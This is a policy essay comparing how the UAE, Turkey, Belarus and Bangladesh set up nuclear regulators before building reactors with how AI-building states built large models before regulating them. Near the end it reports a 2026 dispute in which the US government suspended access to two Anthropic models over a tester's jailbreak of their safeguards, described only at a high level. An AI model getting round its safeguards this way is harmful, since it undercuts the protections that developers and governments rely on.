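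The reference plant, Shin Kori 3, was still under construction when FANR issued its licence in July 2012, and did not start operating until December 2016. FANR therefore had a review of the design to draw on, but no operating experience with it. The NRC did not certify the design until 2019. The supplier's home regulator had done the Korean evaluation, and any mistake in it that FANR missed would have carried over to Barakah. The review team recommended that FANR write an internal procedure for using lessons from abroad, notably from the supplier's country.

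The Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, less than three months into the review. FANR told ENEC to assess what the accident meant for Barakah and report back by the end of the year. ENEC identified changes to help the plant cope with a complete loss of power or of its normal cooling water, and FANR took them into account.

FANR granted the licence on 17 July 2012, after a review of almost 19 months, and ENEC started construction two days later. ENEC had aimed to pour the first concrete on 1 July. The review had to take account of the Fukushima accident, yet it ended only about two weeks after that target. FANR may have planned well, or it may have worked to the date its applicant wanted, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

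### Why the first operating licence took so long

The operating licence review took three times as long as the construction review. On 26 March 2015, ENEC submitted an application of about 15,000 pages for a licence to operate Units 1 and 2. It received the licence for Unit 1 almost 59 months later. In 2011, ENEC had planned to start commercial operation on 1 May 2017, but Unit 1 missed that date by almost four years.

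Part of the delay came before the reactor was finished. ENEC had planned to load fuel in August 2017, but early that year it postponed start-up to 2018. Builders completed Unit 1 in March 2018, and ENEC then expected to load fuel in May.

Nawah Energy Company, which ENEC owns with KEPCO and which was going to run the plant, reviewed its own readiness early in 2018. According to the World Nuclear Association, FANR made over 400 adverse findings on that review, covering a wide range of technical, organisational and management issues, and start-up slipped by at least 18 months while Nawah dealt with them. One underlying problem was that Arabic and Korean speakers had to work together in English, which some did not yet know well enough. In May 2018 Nawah publicly explained the delay by saying that its operators needed time to complete their preparations and obtain the regulator's approval.

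ENEC and KEPCO set up Nawah, the company that would operate the plant, in May 2016, only 15 months before the planned fuel loading and more than six years after FANR's founding. According to the IAEA profile, the country's first reactor operators were certified in 2019, after a three-year training programme, so the staff seem not to have been ready for the plan to load fuel in May 2018. The IAEA's milestones apply to operators as well as regulators, and in the UAE the operator lagged.

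The security review also took years. *Nuclear Security*, a paper by FANR employees Al Saadi and Winter, describes the review of the application's chapter on protecting the plant against theft and sabotage. Between 2015 and 2019, FANR sent ENEC more than 150 requests for information on that chapter. ENEC had to revise its cyber security manual six times. In May 2017, FANR rejected ENEC's first assessment of the plant's vulnerability to attack because the assessment lacked the information needed to begin a review. ENEC sent a new version in August 2017 and another in December 2018.

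Besides reviewing documents, FANR's inspectors checked that the builders had followed the approved design, and reported problems to ENEC so that it could correct them before loading fuel. They inspected the cyber security measures at Barakah and at Westinghouse's headquarters in Pittsburgh, and in October 2019 they checked the physical protection system and the plant's readiness to operate. ENEC ran a security exercise on 14 November. FANR's board received the safety evaluation, the inspection reports and the results of the exercises together, and issued the licence in February 2020.

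FANR did not require ENEC to finish all its security work before loading fuel. ENEC was following an eight-step American plan for cyber security, and Al Saadi and Winter report that it had completed six steps by then, leaving the last two for 2020 and 2022. FANR also postponed its review of one of ENEC's supporting security documents. A regulator can therefore grant an operating licence while some work is unfinished, but it has to judge which gaps can wait.

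FANR could use the Korean evaluation to speed up its review of the design, but it had no similar evaluation of Nawah, a new company that had never run a reactor and had staff from many countries. The World Nuclear Association credits the UAE with showing that a newcomer can move faster by working on several things at once, hiring experienced foreigners and choosing a builder with a record of finishing on time. The experience of the regulator and the construction review supports this claim, but Nawah's does not, at least when measured against the schedule ENEC had announced.

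### Can FANR be independent?

Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan was both president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi in 2009. As president he issued the law that created FANR, and three months later, as ruler, he issued the decree that created ENEC. The Abu Dhabi government wholly owns ENEC, and its finance department agreed to lend the Barakah project up to $16.2 billion. The cabinet appoints FANR's board, and the chairman sends an annual report to the Minister of Presidential Affairs. The country's leaders therefore controlled who made FANR's decisions and had a great deal of money and prestige at stake in them.

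The UAE's nuclear regulator and promoter also share people and projects, in a country with few nuclear specialists. Hamad Alkaabi, the deputy chairman of FANR's board in the 2022 profile, was also the UAE's ambassador to the IAEA and its special representative for international nuclear cooperation. Viktorsson lists the foreign ministry among the bodies that manage the nuclear programme, with responsibility for coordinating policy. In 2020 FANR joined ENEC and Khalifa University in setting up a research centre to develop the country's nuclear technology. None of this proves that anyone has pressed FANR to approve something unsafe.

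By law, FANR belongs to no other organisation and has no legal relationship with any promoter of nuclear power. It alone can issue licences, and it can enter a site at any time. Its board members may not take part in any activity it regulates. FANR's managers told the IAEA team in 2011 that they would put safety first even if this delayed the plant, and a board member supported them. The team also spoke to ENEC and concluded that FANR's independence in practice was "high and satisfactory".

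The reviewers asked whether FANR would be able to build up its staff fast enough for ENEC's schedule and, if not, how people would react to a delay. They acknowledged that both questions were hypothetical in 2011, because FANR had not yet had to delay anything important. They also pointed out that the Ministry of Presidential Affairs was not directly responsible for energy policy. This addresses the narrow concern about FANR reporting to a promoter of nuclear power, but not the broader concern that the same leadership stands above both FANR and ENEC. The IAEA recognizes in its requirements that no regulator is entirely separate from the rest of government, and asks only that it can decide without undue pressure.

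FANR also points to outside reviews. By 2022 it had hosted 11 IAEA missions. A follow-up in 2015 found that it had addressed 43 of the 48 findings from 2011, which the IAEA called a significant accomplishment. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an advisory board under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, found "strong evidence of commitment to regulatory independence and competence". But the UAE set up that board and requested the IAEA missions. The IAEA's *Mission Report on the Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2018) opens with a disclaimer that its findings are not an endorsement of a country's nuclear infrastructure.

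The best evidence that FANR did more than approve the project is that Unit 1 stood finished for almost two years before it received its licence, at a heavy cost to a state that had expected its electricity in 2017. In October 2017, according to the World Nuclear Association, IAEA experts reviewing the plant's readiness reported favourably. In the middle of 2018 another IAEA team described the country as "well-focused", with some work still to do. FANR had by then made its 400 adverse findings.

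The delay is weaker evidence of how FANR would act in a direct conflict with the country's leaders. Nawah publicly accepted it, and the leaders had good reasons to avoid an accident at the first nuclear plant in the Arab world, so they and FANR may have wanted the same thing. A harder test would be a case in which the leaders pressed for a reactor to start and FANR refused.

Outsiders also had few ways to challenge FANR if it was too lenient. In 2011, the IAEA reviewers found no public hearings in the licensing of the site. An applicant that lost could appeal to FANR's board, the same body that had made the decision. The reviewers could not confirm that anyone else had a right of appeal, or that a court could hear an appeal, and suggested that the government provide for an independent review.

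## Turkey, Belarus and Bangladesh: other orders and their results

Turkey, Belarus and Bangladesh each ordered their first nuclear power plant from Rosatom, using the VVER-1200, a Russian pressurised-water reactor that produces about 1,200 megawatts. Turkey and Belarus had a nuclear regulator years before they signed with Russia, whereas the UAE founded FANR only three months before its contract. Bangladesh reached an agreement with Rosatom before it had a regulator, but had one by the time it signed the main contract. On dates alone, all three followed the regulator-before-reactor rule about as well as the UAE did, but their regulators had other weaknesses. Turkey's was part of a body with wider tasks, Belarus's was part of a ministry, and Bangladesh's was new and took advice from the supplier's country.

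### Turkey: a new regulator after the licence

The Turkish Atomic Energy Authority (TAEK) dates from 1982, 28 years before Turkey and Russia agreed on a plant at Akkuyu, on the Mediterranean coast. It answered directly to the prime minister. The European Commission's *Support to the Regulatory Authority of Turkey*, a summary of an EU training project, describes TAEK as a regulator with one department that did its nuclear regulatory work. TAEK also ran research centres and advised the government on nuclear policy. It can therefore fairly be described as both a promoter and a regulator of nuclear power, although it neither sold nor owned the plant.

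Rosatom builds, owns and runs Akkuyu, so Turkey's regulator has to oversee an operator owned by a foreign state. According to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026), the 2010 agreement's target was to commission the first unit within seven years of receiving all the construction permits. Because that period began only once the permits were received, it put no deadline on the regulator's review. The construction licence came eight years after the agreement.

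During the review, TAEK asked the IAEA to examine how the design would cope with earthquakes, tsunamis, aircraft crashes and poor ground, as Power Technology's *IAEA completes site and external events design review of Akkuyu nuclear plant* describes. The IAEA's team leader for external hazards thought the timing important because TAEK was still working through the licence documents. The IAEA had carried out a similar review in 2015.

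TAEK granted the licence on 2 April 2018, and the builders poured the first safety-related concrete the next day, the IAEA reported. Presidents Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Vladimir Putin took part in the opening ceremony. TAEK could hardly have refused the licence that week, though it may have settled its technical doubts long before.

Problems with the concrete appeared within months. In May 2019 the Turkish news outlet Habertürk reported that the regulator had twice found cracks in the foundation. Belsat's *Turkey finds cracks in its nuclear power plant foundation made by Rosatom*, citing that report, says that the first crack was found in July 2018, Rosatom replaced the concrete, another crack appeared, and the repairs ended in September. Protothema's *Cracks discovered during construction of Turkey’s first nuclear plant!* (2019) says that TAEK found the cracks and that they delayed the work.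 According to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2019), Rosatom replied that the cracks occurred at an early stage of testing and that repouring the concrete had not affected its deadlines. All these accounts go back to Habertürk, so they do not confirm one another.

If Habertürk was right, TAEK, a regulator with mixed duties, found a serious defect and the builder corrected it. The public learned of it from the press about eight months after the repairs. The episode reflects well on TAEK's inspectors but not on its openness.

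Turkey created a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Authority (NDK), just after construction began. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Türkiye* (2022) traces NDK to a decree that was part of the country's change to a presidential system in July 2018. NDK took over TAEK's regulatory staff, so the change was mainly institutional. After the Constitutional Court ruled on the decree, a new law and a second decree re-established NDK in March 2022, the second change to the regulator's legal basis in the first four years of construction.

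The 2022 decree forbids anyone to give NDK instructions, and NDK has its own budget, funded mainly by fees. But Turkish law links every regulator to a ministry so that somebody can represent it in parliament, and NDK is linked to the energy ministry. The president appoints NDK's head and board. The IAEA team found that NDK had no duties that conflicted with regulating safety, and it discussed with NDK how the ministry link affected NDK's independence. The energy ministry was also the formal beneficiary of the EU project that trained the regulator's staff.

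That project shows how much TAEK and then NDK still had to learn while Akkuyu was being built. It ran from November 2017 to February 2022, cost the EU about €1.7 million, and took 15 months longer than planned because of the pandemic and the change of regulator. French and German experts taught the staff how to check accident analyses, including calculations for the VVER-1200. Turkish inspectors trained at Flamanville in France and Hinkley Point C in Britain, and the contractor observed ten of their inspections in Turkey, Russia and Ukraine. The project also helped NDK draft rules for overseeing component manufacture and plant construction. Under the Milestones guidance, all construction regulations should be in place before construction starts, so Turkey was late in meeting this requirement.

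The IAEA's 16 outside experts, one of them from Bangladesh, visited in September 2022, more than four years after the first concrete was poured. They called NDK a committed regulator and praised a scholarship scheme under which 132 students were abroad preparing to work for it. They also found that it had not finished its regulations and guides and had no systematic way to judge advice from its technical support organisation, NÜTED. Turkish law did not provide for public input into NDK's decisions. NDK still needed an inspection programme for commissioning and operation, but this was less of a failing in 2022 because the IAEA's sequence lets that work wait. The IAEA announced that NDK's president, Zafer Demircan, welcomed the report and promised further alignment with international standards.

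In March 2021 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, urged Turkey to make sure that NDK and NÜTED were fully prepared for the remaining inspections and licences. It also wanted Turkey to ask for outside reviews, according to *IEA Calls For More Government Support On Akkuyu Nuclear Station Commissioning* (Dalton, 2021). Turkey had already requested the IAEA mission in February 2020.

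By mid-November 2026 Akkuyu's first reactor still contained no fuel. Rosatom had begun the last large tests, which Haber's *Akkuyu NGS'de son aşama* (2026) describes. Engineers fill the core with dummy fuel, heat the cooling water to 285°C at a pressure of 16.5 megapascals, and check pipes, electrical equipment and safety systems. They then inspect the equipment again, and NDK decides whether start-up may begin. Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, told reporters he hoped to load fuel in December and supply electricity in January or February. World Nuclear News reports that 17 experts from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which plant operators review one another, had also visited.

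The original plan was to have all four reactors running by 2026. If the agreement's seven years began with the 2018 licence, the target date for the first unit passed in 2025. The fuel has been on site since April 2023. Nothing published so far attributes the delay to NDK, and the pandemic and Western sanctions on Russia are other possible explanations.

Akkuyu is 90 kilometres from Cyprus, where demonstrators gathered in Nicosia in 2017. Cyprus Mail's *Akkuyu nuclear power station, 90km from Cyprus, to be operational ‘next year’* (2026) reports that The Left group in the European Parliament warned in 2015 that building in an earthquake zone put the whole region at risk. Turkey's energy minister, Alparslan Bayraktar, answered in October 2026 that the country was bound by international conventions and that "nothing has been left to chance". The IAEA's site reviews answer the earthquake objection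 better than the minister's assurance because they addressed that hazard directly. However, the reviews only advise Turkey's regulator, and Cyprus has no vote on the licence.

### Belarus: a regulator inside a ministry

Belarus set up its nuclear regulator, Gosatomnadzor, in late 2007 as a department of the Ministry for Emergency Situations. The government decided in 2008 to build a nuclear plant. It signed an agreement with Russia in March 2011 and the main contract in July 2012, and builders poured the first concrete near Ostrovets in November 2013. Báo Mới's *Kinh nghiệm về an toàn điện hạt nhân*, a Vietnamese report based on interviews at the plant, dates the first concrete to 2011, the year of the agreement. Gosatomnadzor had existed for more than three years when the agreement was signed and nearly five when the contract was signed.

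Gosatomnadzor, the Belarusian nuclear regulator, is a department of the ministry that deals with fires, floods and accidents, while the energy ministry promoted the plant. The two roles are more clearly separated than in Turkey, where the regulator is tied to the energy ministry. But a department cannot easily refuse something its minister accepts. Both ministers also answered to President Alexander Lukashenko, whose government had chosen to build the plant, so Belarus has the same problem as the UAE, where one leadership oversees both regulator and promoter.

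Belarus made heavy use of the IAEA's services. The IAEA counts two newcomers as having started a reactor after preparing with its Milestones guidance. One is the UAE, and the other must be Belarus. Belarus also helped develop the method for reviewing countries at the end of Phase 3, an IAEA official told Nuclear Engineering International. According to Báo Mới, by 2022 Belarus had hosted every mission the IAEA recommends to newcomers, and international teams had confirmed the plant's safety. The IAEA does not present its missions as endorsements. The number of missions is evidence that Belarus was willing to be reviewed, but it does not show whether the country's regulator, Gosatomnadzor, could overrule the government.

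The best-known construction incident at Ostrovets happened in July 2016, when the first unit's reactor vessel slipped to the ground while workers were moving it. A local opposition activist made the accident public about two weeks later, and the energy ministry then confirmed it. Rosatom maintained that the vessel was undamaged but agreed to replace it, and the energy minister announced the decision. Replacing the vessel was cautious, but the public heard about the possible damage from an activist and then from the ministry promoting the plant, when it should have been able to hear from the regulator.

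The first unit began supplying electricity in November 2020 and the second in May 2023. They entered commercial operation in June 2021 and November 2023, according to Báo Mới's *Nhà máy điện hạt nhân Belarus và những đổi thay ở Ostrovets*, and the plant now meets about 40% of the country's electricity demand. It reports radiation readings online and on public display boards in the town.

Lithuania, whose capital, Vilnius, is close to the plant, has objected since the project began. Its nuclear regulator, VATESI, wrote to Belarus again in September 2026. According to tv3.lt's *VATESI kreipėsi į Baltarusiją dėl Astravo AE*, VATESI's main complaint is that Belarus chose the site without assessing the surrounding population as IAEA standards require. About a third of Lithuania's people live in the region that VATESI thinks the assessment should have covered. VATESI was still waiting for answers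 on how equipment would withstand earthquakes, on fire hazards and on the recommendations from the plant's stress tests, which Europe introduced after Fukushima. It also asked Belarus to explain the technical causes of unplanned shutdowns and their effect on safety.

One of VATESI's questions concerns the crash of a large commercial aircraft. The plant's managers told Vietnamese reporters that the reactor building would survive a 20-tonne aircraft hitting it at 100 metres per second. A loaded medium-sized airliner can weigh more than three times as much, so their claim does not answer VATESI's question. The building may withstand a heavier impact, but Belarus would have to supply the analysis to show this.

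VATESI's head, Michailas Demčenka, complained that Belarus did not reply with specific safety measures, completed or planned, while it was preparing to build another reactor. In October 2026 the Lithuanian foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, raised the matter with the head of the IAEA. tv3.lt's *Su TATENA vadovu susitikęs Budrys perspėjo* quotes him as having serious doubts about the safety culture at Ostrovets and other plants Rosatom was building. Later that month Lithuania practised its response to radioactive contamination 30 kilometres from the Ostrovets plant, according to Pozirk's *Lithuania holding nuclear safety drill near Belarusian border* (2026).

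Lithuania had also stopped buying electricity from Belarus when the first reactor started. A more independent regulator might have reduced the distrust that cost Belarus those sales. But Budrys raised Ostrovets at a meeting that also covered Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy system, and Lithuania would probably have mistrusted a Russian plant near its capital whoever licensed it. VATESI's complaint about the site is easier to separate from the politics, because Belarus could answer it by publishing the missing assessment.

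### Bangladesh: a young regulator and a Russian supplier

Rosatom signed an agreement in February 2011 to build two reactors at Rooppur for the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Commission (BAEC), which at the time both promoted nuclear energy and regulated radiation. A 2012 law provided for a separate regulator, the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA), which was set up in early 2013. The main contract, worth $12.65 billion, followed in December 2015. BAERA licensed the site in June 2016, six months after the contract, and construction in November 2017. Building began that month, almost five years after BAERA was set up (World Nuclear News, *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy*, 2026).

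Bangladesh arranged Russian help for its regulator before that regulator existed. In February 2012 the science ministry signed an agreement under which Rostechnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator, would advise on rules, licensing and supervision. Rostechnadzor was a sensible source of expertise because it knew the VVER-1200. But the agreement meant that the same country designed and built the plant, lent most of the money for it and advised its regulator. FANR used Korean evaluations too, but it hired few Koreans. BAERA also has a technical support organisation. Experts from that organisation and BAERA's own inspectors watched the plant's first connection to the grid, as Bangladesh Chronicle's *Rooppur’s first grid connection* describes. The Russian contractor's experts were there to support the plant's operators.

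BAERA and BAEC both come under the science ministry, so one ministry is responsible for both the project's success and the body that may have to stop it. In November 2026 the minister, the chairmen of both bodies and the head of the plant company attended the grid connection ceremony together, according to Ajker Patrika's *Rooppur plant starts supplying electricity to national grid*. Their attendance does not prove anything about BAERA's decisions.

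Bangladesh has nonetheless licensed its plant in stages, with approval required before each one. BAERA issued the operating licence on 16 April 2026, and the operator finished loading the fuel in May and started the first chain reaction on 11 October. BAERA then allowed the operator to begin raising the power, and the plant produced its first electricity on 17 November at about 350 megawatts. BAERA must approve each further increase, and the plant needs a separate licence before commercial operation. The plant company expects trial running to last ten months.

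The operator had the fuel on site from October 2023, two and a half years before it received a licence to use it. BAERA therefore did not grant the licence simply because the fuel had arrived. It is harder to say whether BAERA delayed the project or the plant was not ready.

Officials speaking anonymously told reporters that they aimed to connect the plant permanently on 21 November, although BAERA had not yet given final approval. BD24Live's *Rooppur's Electricity Connected to National Grid for the First Time*, which reported their remarks, adds that the government was planning a ceremony that the prime minister and Putin might join by video. BAERA's chairman, Mahmudul Hasan, insisted that BAERA had to approve the connection and that all the safety measures had to be in place first.

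BD24Live also reports that an IAEA team expressed satisfaction with Rooppur's emergency preparations the day before the plant was connected to the grid. The reactor had already been running at low power for five weeks. Under the Milestones guidance, a country should complete and test its emergency arrangements before the fuel arrives, but the IAEA visited three years after the fuel arrived. Bangladesh may have met the condition earlier, but the IAEA team confirmed it late. The team's verdict covered emergency planning, not BAERA's independence or the quality of its reviews.

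No construction defect at Rooppur has drawn as much attention as the cracks at Akkuyu or the fallen vessel at Ostrovets. The builders may have made fewer mistakes, or BAERA may have found fewer or published less. No neighbouring state has campaigned against Rooppur the way Lithuania has against Ostrovets, and India, the nearest neighbour, has cooperated in the project.

### The four newcomers side by side

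| | UAE (Barakah) | Turkey (Akkuyu) | Belarus (Ostrovets) | Bangladesh (Rooppur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator founded | September 2009 | 1982 (TAEK), 2018 (NDK) | Late 2007 | Early 2013 |
| Deal with the supplier | Contract December 2009 | Agreement 2010 | Agreement March 2011, contract July 2012 | Agreement February 2011, contract December 2015 |
| First concrete | July 2012, two days after the licence | April 2018, one day after the licence | November 2013 | November 2017, the month of the licence |
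| First unit in mid-November 2026 | In commercial operation since April 2021 | In hot tests, without fuel | In commercial operation since June 2021 | On trial, first electricity on 17 November |
| Regulator's place in the state | Own board, which the cabinet appoints | Own board, which the president appoints, with a link to the energy ministry | Department of the emergency ministry | Under the science ministry, like the plant's owner |
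| IAEA reviewers on the regulator or its work | Independence "high and satisfactory" in 2011, but many vacancies and dependence on foreigners | Committed, but with regulations and guides unfinished in 2022 | Hosted every recommended mission, by the plant's account | Satisfied with the plant's emergency preparations in 2026 |
| Reported defects and incidents | More than 400 findings on the operator's readiness | Cracks in the foundation | Reactor vessel slipped to the ground; later unplanned shutdowns | None that drew wide attention |

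The UAE, often the model for newcomers, had the youngest regulator both when it signed its contract and when it started construction. The regulator, FANR, made up for this by hiring experienced staff. Turkey had the oldest regulator and still had to write construction rules and train inspectors after building had begun. Age is a poor measure of readiness, which is why the IAEA's sequence is based on what a regulator can do at each stage.

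### How far four cases can test the rule

No severe accident has happened at any of these plants, but this is very weak evidence of how good their regulators are, because severe accidents are rare and the reactors are new. Five large power reactors worldwide have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Barakah and Ostrovets together have run for fewer than 40 reactor-years, even counting all four Barakah reactors from the date of the first operating licence. Akkuyu has not yet operated, and Rooppur has run for a few weeks.

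Suppose that a good regulator keeps the yearly risk of a meltdown at 1 in 4,000 per reactor, and that a bad one lets it rise to 1 in 400. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of no meltdown in *n* reactor-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 40 reactor-years this is 99% with the good regulator and about 90% with the bad one, so a clean record is almost as likely with either. The four sites will have 12 reactors once Akkuyu and Rooppur are complete. Even under the bad regulator, it would take about 100 years of running all 12 for the chance of a clean record to fall to 5%. Supporters of an AI regulator therefore cannot cite the newcomers as evidence that regulators prevent accidents.

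Defects are more common than accidents and so offer more to compare, but a long list of defects can mean a careless builder or a careful inspector. FANR's 400 findings probably reflect well on FANR, while Rooppur's lack of reported defects is ambiguous. The IAEA warns at the front of its report on Turkey against comparing countries by the number of recommendations their reviews produce. It is more useful to compare whether the builder had to redo the work after a defect was found, who made that decision, and whether the public heard of the defect from the regulator. Turkey and Belarus did reasonably well at getting work redone, but both did badly on openness.

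Delays are even harder to interpret. The UAE took eight years and nine months to go from first concrete to commercial operation, and Belarus took seven years and seven months. Rooppur's first unit is still in trial operation after nine years. Belarus's speed might be due to a compliant regulator, an experienced supplier or Russian finance, and the dates are consistent with all three. A delay is evidence of a working regulator only when someone can trace it to the regulator, as at Barakah.

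Neighbours' trust is a result in its own right, because a plant they fear causes political problems even if it never has an accident. But their trust is a poor measure of the regulator's quality. Qatar complained to the IAEA about Barakah in 2019, during a bitter dispute with the UAE, even though FANR had received good reviews.

The comparison is also limited because Rosatom is building Akkuyu, Ostrovets and Rooppur to closely related designs, so they are not fully independent cases. If all three turn out well, much of the credit may belong to Rosatom's engineering and Russia's own review of the design. The UAE, the one newcomer with a different supplier, is also much richer than the others and hired its experts from around the world, so a difference between Barakah and the rest could come from the reactor, the money or the regulator. Four cases are too few to separate these causes.

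The IAEA defends its order mostly on grounds of cost, warning newcomers that neglecting any of its 19 infrastructure issues "may lead to costly delays or even project failure". But the table covers only countries that got as far as building a plant, so it omits any project that failed for lack of a regulator or that a government sensibly dropped after seeing how much preparation it needed. Jordan asked for the first IAEA infrastructure review in 2009 and has not built a nuclear power plant. By 2018 the agency had carried out 23 such reviews in 17 countries, most of which have no reactor under construction. Studying what happened in those countries, and whether the state of their regulators had anything to do with it, would test the rule better than further comparing the four that went ahead.

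## The order that AI-building states have followed

All four nuclear newcomers had a regulator of some kind before their builders poured any concrete. States that build AI have followed the opposite order. In the United States, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the UAE, developers built large general-purpose models first, governments then opened testing bodies, and lawmakers regulated the models later or not at all.

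### Four dates in five jurisdictions

The table counts a model as large if it has more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It assigns each model to the place where its developers worked, regardless of where their computers were. It dates each law from the month its duties on developers began to apply. It dates each power to stop a model from the month officials could first use it, except in the United States, where the likely statute dates from 2018 but officials first used it against a model in June 2026. Numbers with plus signs are months since the first model.

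| | First large general-purpose model | First government testing body | First binding law on such models | First power to stop or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-3 (OpenAI), May 2020 | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 (+42) | California's frontier AI act, January 2026 (+68) | Export-control directive, June 2026 (+73) |
| South Korea | HyperCLOVA (Naver), May 2021 | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 (+42) | AI Basic Act, January 2026 (+56) | AI Basic Act, January 2026 (+56), for breaches only |
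| United Kingdom | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2021 | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 (+23) | None | None |
| European Union | BLOOM (BigScience), July 2022 | AI Office, February 2024 (+19) | AI Act, August 2025 (+37) | AI Act, August 2026 (+49) |
| UAE | Falcon 180B (Technology Innovation Institute), September 2023 | National AI Test and Validation Lab, May 2026 (+32) | None | None |

The testing bodies came 19 to 42 months after each state's first model, and the laws came 37 to 68 months after it. In December 2026, Britain still had no law 60 months after its first model, and the UAE had none after 39 months.

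Other definitions would move the dates but not change the order. A lower size threshold would make the first models older and the gaps longer. A stricter one could start the American count at GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the US institute would then have followed the first model by eight months and California's law by 34. BLOOM is the least clear entry, because researchers from many countries trained it together on a French public supercomputer. The order would reverse only if no model released so far counted as the equivalent of a reactor.

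The American date for a binding law is also open to dispute. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting duties on AI developers, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. Counting that order would cut the American gap to 41 months, but it would also mean that the federal government dropped its binding rules after 15 months. A nuclear newcomer that repealed its reactor rules after signing a contract would fail the IAEA's review.

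China, which the table leaves out, also built before it regulated. Its developers announced models of this size in 2021, and its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Those rules include something like a gate, because a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering certain AI services to the public.

### What officials can do about a model in late 2026

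The European Commission has the clearest legal powers of the five. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, among other duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

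But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. It has to notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, and may then go ahead. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can act against a model after release, much as a nuclear regulator can close a running plant, but it issues nothing like an operating licence.

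South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers to identify, assess and reduce the safety risks of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and few if any Korean models are likely to have reached it. The science ministry can investigate a developer and order it to stop or correct a breach. This is much narrower than a power to withdraw a dangerous model, because a developer could have such a model without breaching the Act. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

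Korea comes closer to the newcomers' order in its national model programme. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, including ones led by Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to build Korean models with public support. The AI Safety Institute had opened nine months earlier, and parliament had passed the Basic Act, though the Act's duties did not yet apply. If we count from the state's programme instead of Naver's private model, Korea had a testing body and a law first. But the ministry that runs the programme also enforces the law.

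### The United States: a power without a regulator

The US has no federal statute on frontier models. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Under the order, nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing.

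Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a letter forbidding access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the two are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

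The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. The government feared that someone could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a method found by a tester enabled a working cyber weapon. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company added that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

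Nobody had designed the legal power for this purpose. The department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security, a legal journal, links this power to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and officials had used it mostly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring such access under the law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog criticises the letter for restricting the models themselves rather than particular dangerous outputs.

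The department relaxed the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. It had already let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release. The dispute ended in an agreement with one company. That agreement settled none of the legal doubts and set no standard for other developers.

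This episode is the best evidence so far of what happens when a government has the power to stop a model before it has a regulator. The United States has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which has voluntary agreements to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). S&P Global reported that when members of Congress asked who had assessed the risk from Anthropic's models, Under Secretary of Commerce Kessler, whose bureau handles export controls, pointed to CAISI. The office with the expertise to assess a model is therefore separate from the office that can stop one, which acts under export law.

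Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's testing institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. But the government intervened only after hundreds of millions of people had access. A licensing regulator would have had to settle the argument before release and give its reasons. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that constrain the government, but Rozenshtein, who thought the government's order legally plausible, also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process.

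Congress has not done so. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary from late 2026, several bipartisan bills would require audits, tests before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. State laws are binding. California's requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws mainly require disclosure and audits, and they create no licence that a state official could refuse after receiving an alarming report.

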